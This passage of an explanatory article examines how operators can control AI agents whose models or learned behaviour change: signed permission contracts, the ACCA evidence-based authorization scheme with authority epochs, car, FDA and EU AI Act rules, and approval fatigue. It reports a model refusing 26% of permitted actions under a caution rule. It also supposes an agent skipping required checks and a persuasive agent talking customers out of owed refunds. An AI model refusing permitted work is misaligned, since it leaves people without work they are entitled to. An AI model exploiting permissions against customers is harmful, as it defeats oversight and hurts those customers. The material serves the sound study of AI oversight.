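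Rice's theorem implies that no checker can always determine what an arbitrary program will do. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend restricting the agent to a limited set of actions whose effects software can follow. That's easy for Fennel, whose agent has three tools, but it would be much harder for a programming agent, which is useful because it can run almost anything.

Qin and colleagues also built both the AEROS software they offer as a working example and the tests, and they ask readers to take this into account. They know of no complete demonstration in which one agent goes through years of learning, updates and repairs under such a contract.

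### Teaching the limits, or testing for them

Teaching a model its limits may not spare an operator all this. In the companion report, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model given a rule drawn from its past refusals chose forbidden actions in 11% of cases, compared with 86% without the rule. But it also refused 26% of similar actions that were permitted, while a general reminder to be careful caused no such refusals. The rule had apparently made the model more cautious without teaching it which actions were permitted.

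GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are more capable, made no errors of either kind, with or without the operator's rule. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the rule would matter in a hard case.

The same two models also took a 24-question multiple-choice test about proper conduct. Both chose the sound answer to every question on all three attempts, so the test would not have revealed a swap between them. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests can't establish which model is running.

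This experiment alone only weakly supports that conclusion. The sound answer was always option A, so a program that printed "A" 24 times would also have matched. The output tests described earlier do much better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about safety questionnaires, because if every competent model gives the same answers, a perfect score doesn't show an operator that its model is still the one it approved.

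### What a fixed contract can miss

A contract can be too narrow from the start, so that the agent can't do its job, or too broad, so that nobody ever needs to sign anything. An agent can also do damage within its permissions. If Fennel's agent drifted into skipping the order lookup, as described earlier, each refund under $50 would still pass the check.

A permission may also become riskier as the agent becomes more capable. A clumsy agent with permission to email customers might write awkward messages, but a much more persuasive one could use the same permission to talk customers out of refunds they were owed. The contract and its hash would be unchanged, even though the permission was granted on the basis of tests of the clumsy agent.

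### Tying authority to current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to address that problem. Its method, ACCA, expands or reduces an agent's permissions as the evidence for them strengthens or weakens, up to a maximum that the operator sets.

It depends on a distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that still applies. Suppose Fennel's tests in March show that the agent handles refunds correctly, and in April Fennel switches to a newer model. The March report is still genuine, and nobody has found a mistake in it, so it's valid. It no longer applies, because it describes a different model. Under ACCA, a piece of evidence counts only if it meets both conditions:

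counts(e, t) = valid(e, t) AND applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here e is the evidence, t is the time and Xₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings. When something changes, the system finds the evidence that depended on it staying the same and works out which claims about the agent are still supported. The operator's policy then converts those claims into permissions. If the permissions change, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one.

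The counter prevents a queued action from going ahead on an outdated approval. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that checked only for approval would still send the order. Under ACCA, the last check before the broker compares the two epoch numbers and rejects the order, even though nobody has edited a policy or revoked a password. The agent then has to apply again under the new limit. The same check would stop a $45 refund that Fennel's agent had queued just before losing the authority to send it.

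An agent's permissions can change even when the agent doesn't. A trading agent's tests may cover only calm markets, for example, so its permissions can change in a crash, when the results no longer apply. Changing permissions in this way is also the only approach here that deals with the frozen agent facing unfamiliar questions in December.

### The simulated trading test

Shajari tested ACCA only in simulated trading, with a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions tested earlier, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. The agent regained its permissions when normal conditions returned. An approval from epoch 1 failed under epoch 2, and no order reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

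These tests show that the program follows its design, but not that the evidence predicted safe trading or that the limits were sensible. Whoever writes the policy still decides how much risk to take. In one test, two policies used the same evidence after the same change. One cut the maximum order to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed orders of up to $5,000 and let live trading continue.

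In the order example, there is also a short gap just after the last check, when the epoch could change with the order already on its way. To close it, the broker's own system would have to compare the epoch numbers as it executes the order, which the test didn't cover.

ACCA also relies on someone to list what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody wrote down that Fennel's March tests depended on the chat template, the agent would keep the same permissions after the template was replaced. Signed manifests had the same problem with incomplete lists.

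The choice is harder for agents that learn, and Shajari didn't test one. If every new note makes the old tests inapplicable, Fennel's agent loses its refund permission every night until somebody reruns the tests. If notes don't count as a change, the agent can change a lot while its permissions stay the same. Fennel would have to decide when to rerun the tests, for example after every 200 notes or whenever the agent writes a note about refunds. Recalculating permissions took under four microseconds in a separate benchmark, so most of the work is in producing fresh evidence.

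ACCA could also work with a statistical gate. Shajari describes a sequence in which one check determines whether a learned change may become active and another determines what the changed agent may do. The new version stays in quarantine until both checks are finished. The agent can request more authority but can't certify its own evidence.

### What the law requires after a change

Regulators of cars and medical devices faced a version of this question before language models were common.

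For vehicles, the main rule is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021. A carmaker needs a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, it has to work out whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If so, it may need an extended or new approval first. It also has to protect the car against tampered updates. These requirements come close to freezing each version, although minor updates can go out without a new approval. As Qin and colleagues point out, the rules were written for cars that don't learn. A car that adjusted its own braking software every night would have no distinct update to assess.

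The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows an approach that is closer to testing every change. A medical device company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

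For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would state the test data and the minimum accuracy. It would not cover a change that missed the minimum or added a different disease. SEA's gate fixes much less in advance, since the agent decides what to propose. The FDA expects a short list of specific changes, so it would be unlikely to approve a plan saying only that the device will improve itself.

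The EU's AI Act comes closest to fixing the limits and allowing change inside them. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Fennel's refund agent probably isn't one, but it might be if it also judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. As published in 2024, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose.

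The Act explicitly allows for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The intended purpose works somewhat like the contract in *Governable Individuals*, because a new purpose needs a new assessment. The comparison is limited, though, because an unplanned change that affects accuracy can also require a new assessment, even if the system's permissions stay the same.

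An operator can become responsible for all this by accident. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that companies take on the provider's duties if they substantially modify somebody else's system for a high-risk use. Fennel could become the provider of a credit-scoring system by adding an adapter that it considered a small adjustment.

None of these rules has yet been applied to a high-risk system under the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, so it's unclear how precisely a provider will have to describe future learning for it to count as planned.

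Unlike ACCA, none of the three regimes automatically shrinks permissions when the evidence no longer applies. Authorities can order a recall or correction, but only after someone notices the problem and investigates it.

### Who holds the key

In *Governable Individuals*, the operator holds the key needed to widen an agent's permissions. This makes sense when the operator also bears the losses. If Fennel signs a $500 refund limit and thieves exploit it, Fennel pays. But Fennel could also use its key to let the agent read customers' private messages, and the customers would bear most of the harm from that. Requiring signatures from two employees doesn't solve this, because both work for the company that gains.

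For such permissions, the contract could require a second signature from someone with a reason to refuse. For example, the payment company could co-sign any increase in the refund limit, and a privacy officer who doesn't report to the sales department could co-sign access to messages. Each extra signature slows legitimate changes, so Fennel should reserve this for permissions whose misuse would mostly hurt other people.

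A key is also useless if its holder doesn't know there is anything to sign. The contract requires a signature for a new model supplier. But if Fennel used a hosted model and the provider replaced it under the same name, the managers would receive no request and would have to discover the change through output tests or attestation.

Under the other approaches, people without a key hold much of the power. Whoever chooses the test tasks and the error budget in SEA largely determines what the agent becomes, as does whoever writes the policy and supplies the evidence in ACCA. If the contractor who sells Fennel its adapter also writes the test reports, the contractor has a large say in how much money the agent can pay out.

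The legal regimes also give companies a good deal of authority over changes. The FDA reviews a change plan once, and after that the company's own staff judge whether each update meets it. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses. Regulators can inspect the records later, but by then patients or customers have been using the changed system.

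### When signing becomes a ritual

Qin and colleagues warn that "a signature demanded too often degrades into ritual", but they don't say how often is too often. The experiment on permission prompts described earlier gives some reason to worry. Managers who sign contracts may be more careful than volunteers in a simulation, but they are also busier, and nobody seems to have measured how well they do.

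Suppose Fennel's agents send 20 requests a day for wider permissions, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The manager will see a harmful request about every 50 working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

The time between opening a request and signing it is better evidence of whether the signer is reading than the refusal rate, which may be low because the requests are all reasonable. Signing a page of changes after ten seconds suggests that the signer isn't reading. Fennel could also occasionally insert a test request that any attentive manager should refuse, such as a refund limit with an extra zero. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to real scans. The release system would have to recognise the test requests and never carry them out, even with a valid signature.

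Most of the improvement has to come from sending fewer requests. Fennel can group related requests, as it does with tool updates. If agents keep asking for the same permission, the contract is probably too narrow, and one careful revision would be better than repeated exceptions. Under ACCA, an agent could also regain a permission automatically once new tests support it, because the operator has already approved the agent's maximum permissions.

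Qin and colleagues suggest tiers, with a lighter approval for routine changes inside a range that the operator has already approved. One manager might be allowed to raise the refund limit by up to 10%, while a larger raise would need two. But if each raise is measured from the previous limit, 25 routine approvals can take the limit from $50 to more than $500 without any single step looking unusual. Fennel should therefore measure every raise from the last limit that two managers approved.
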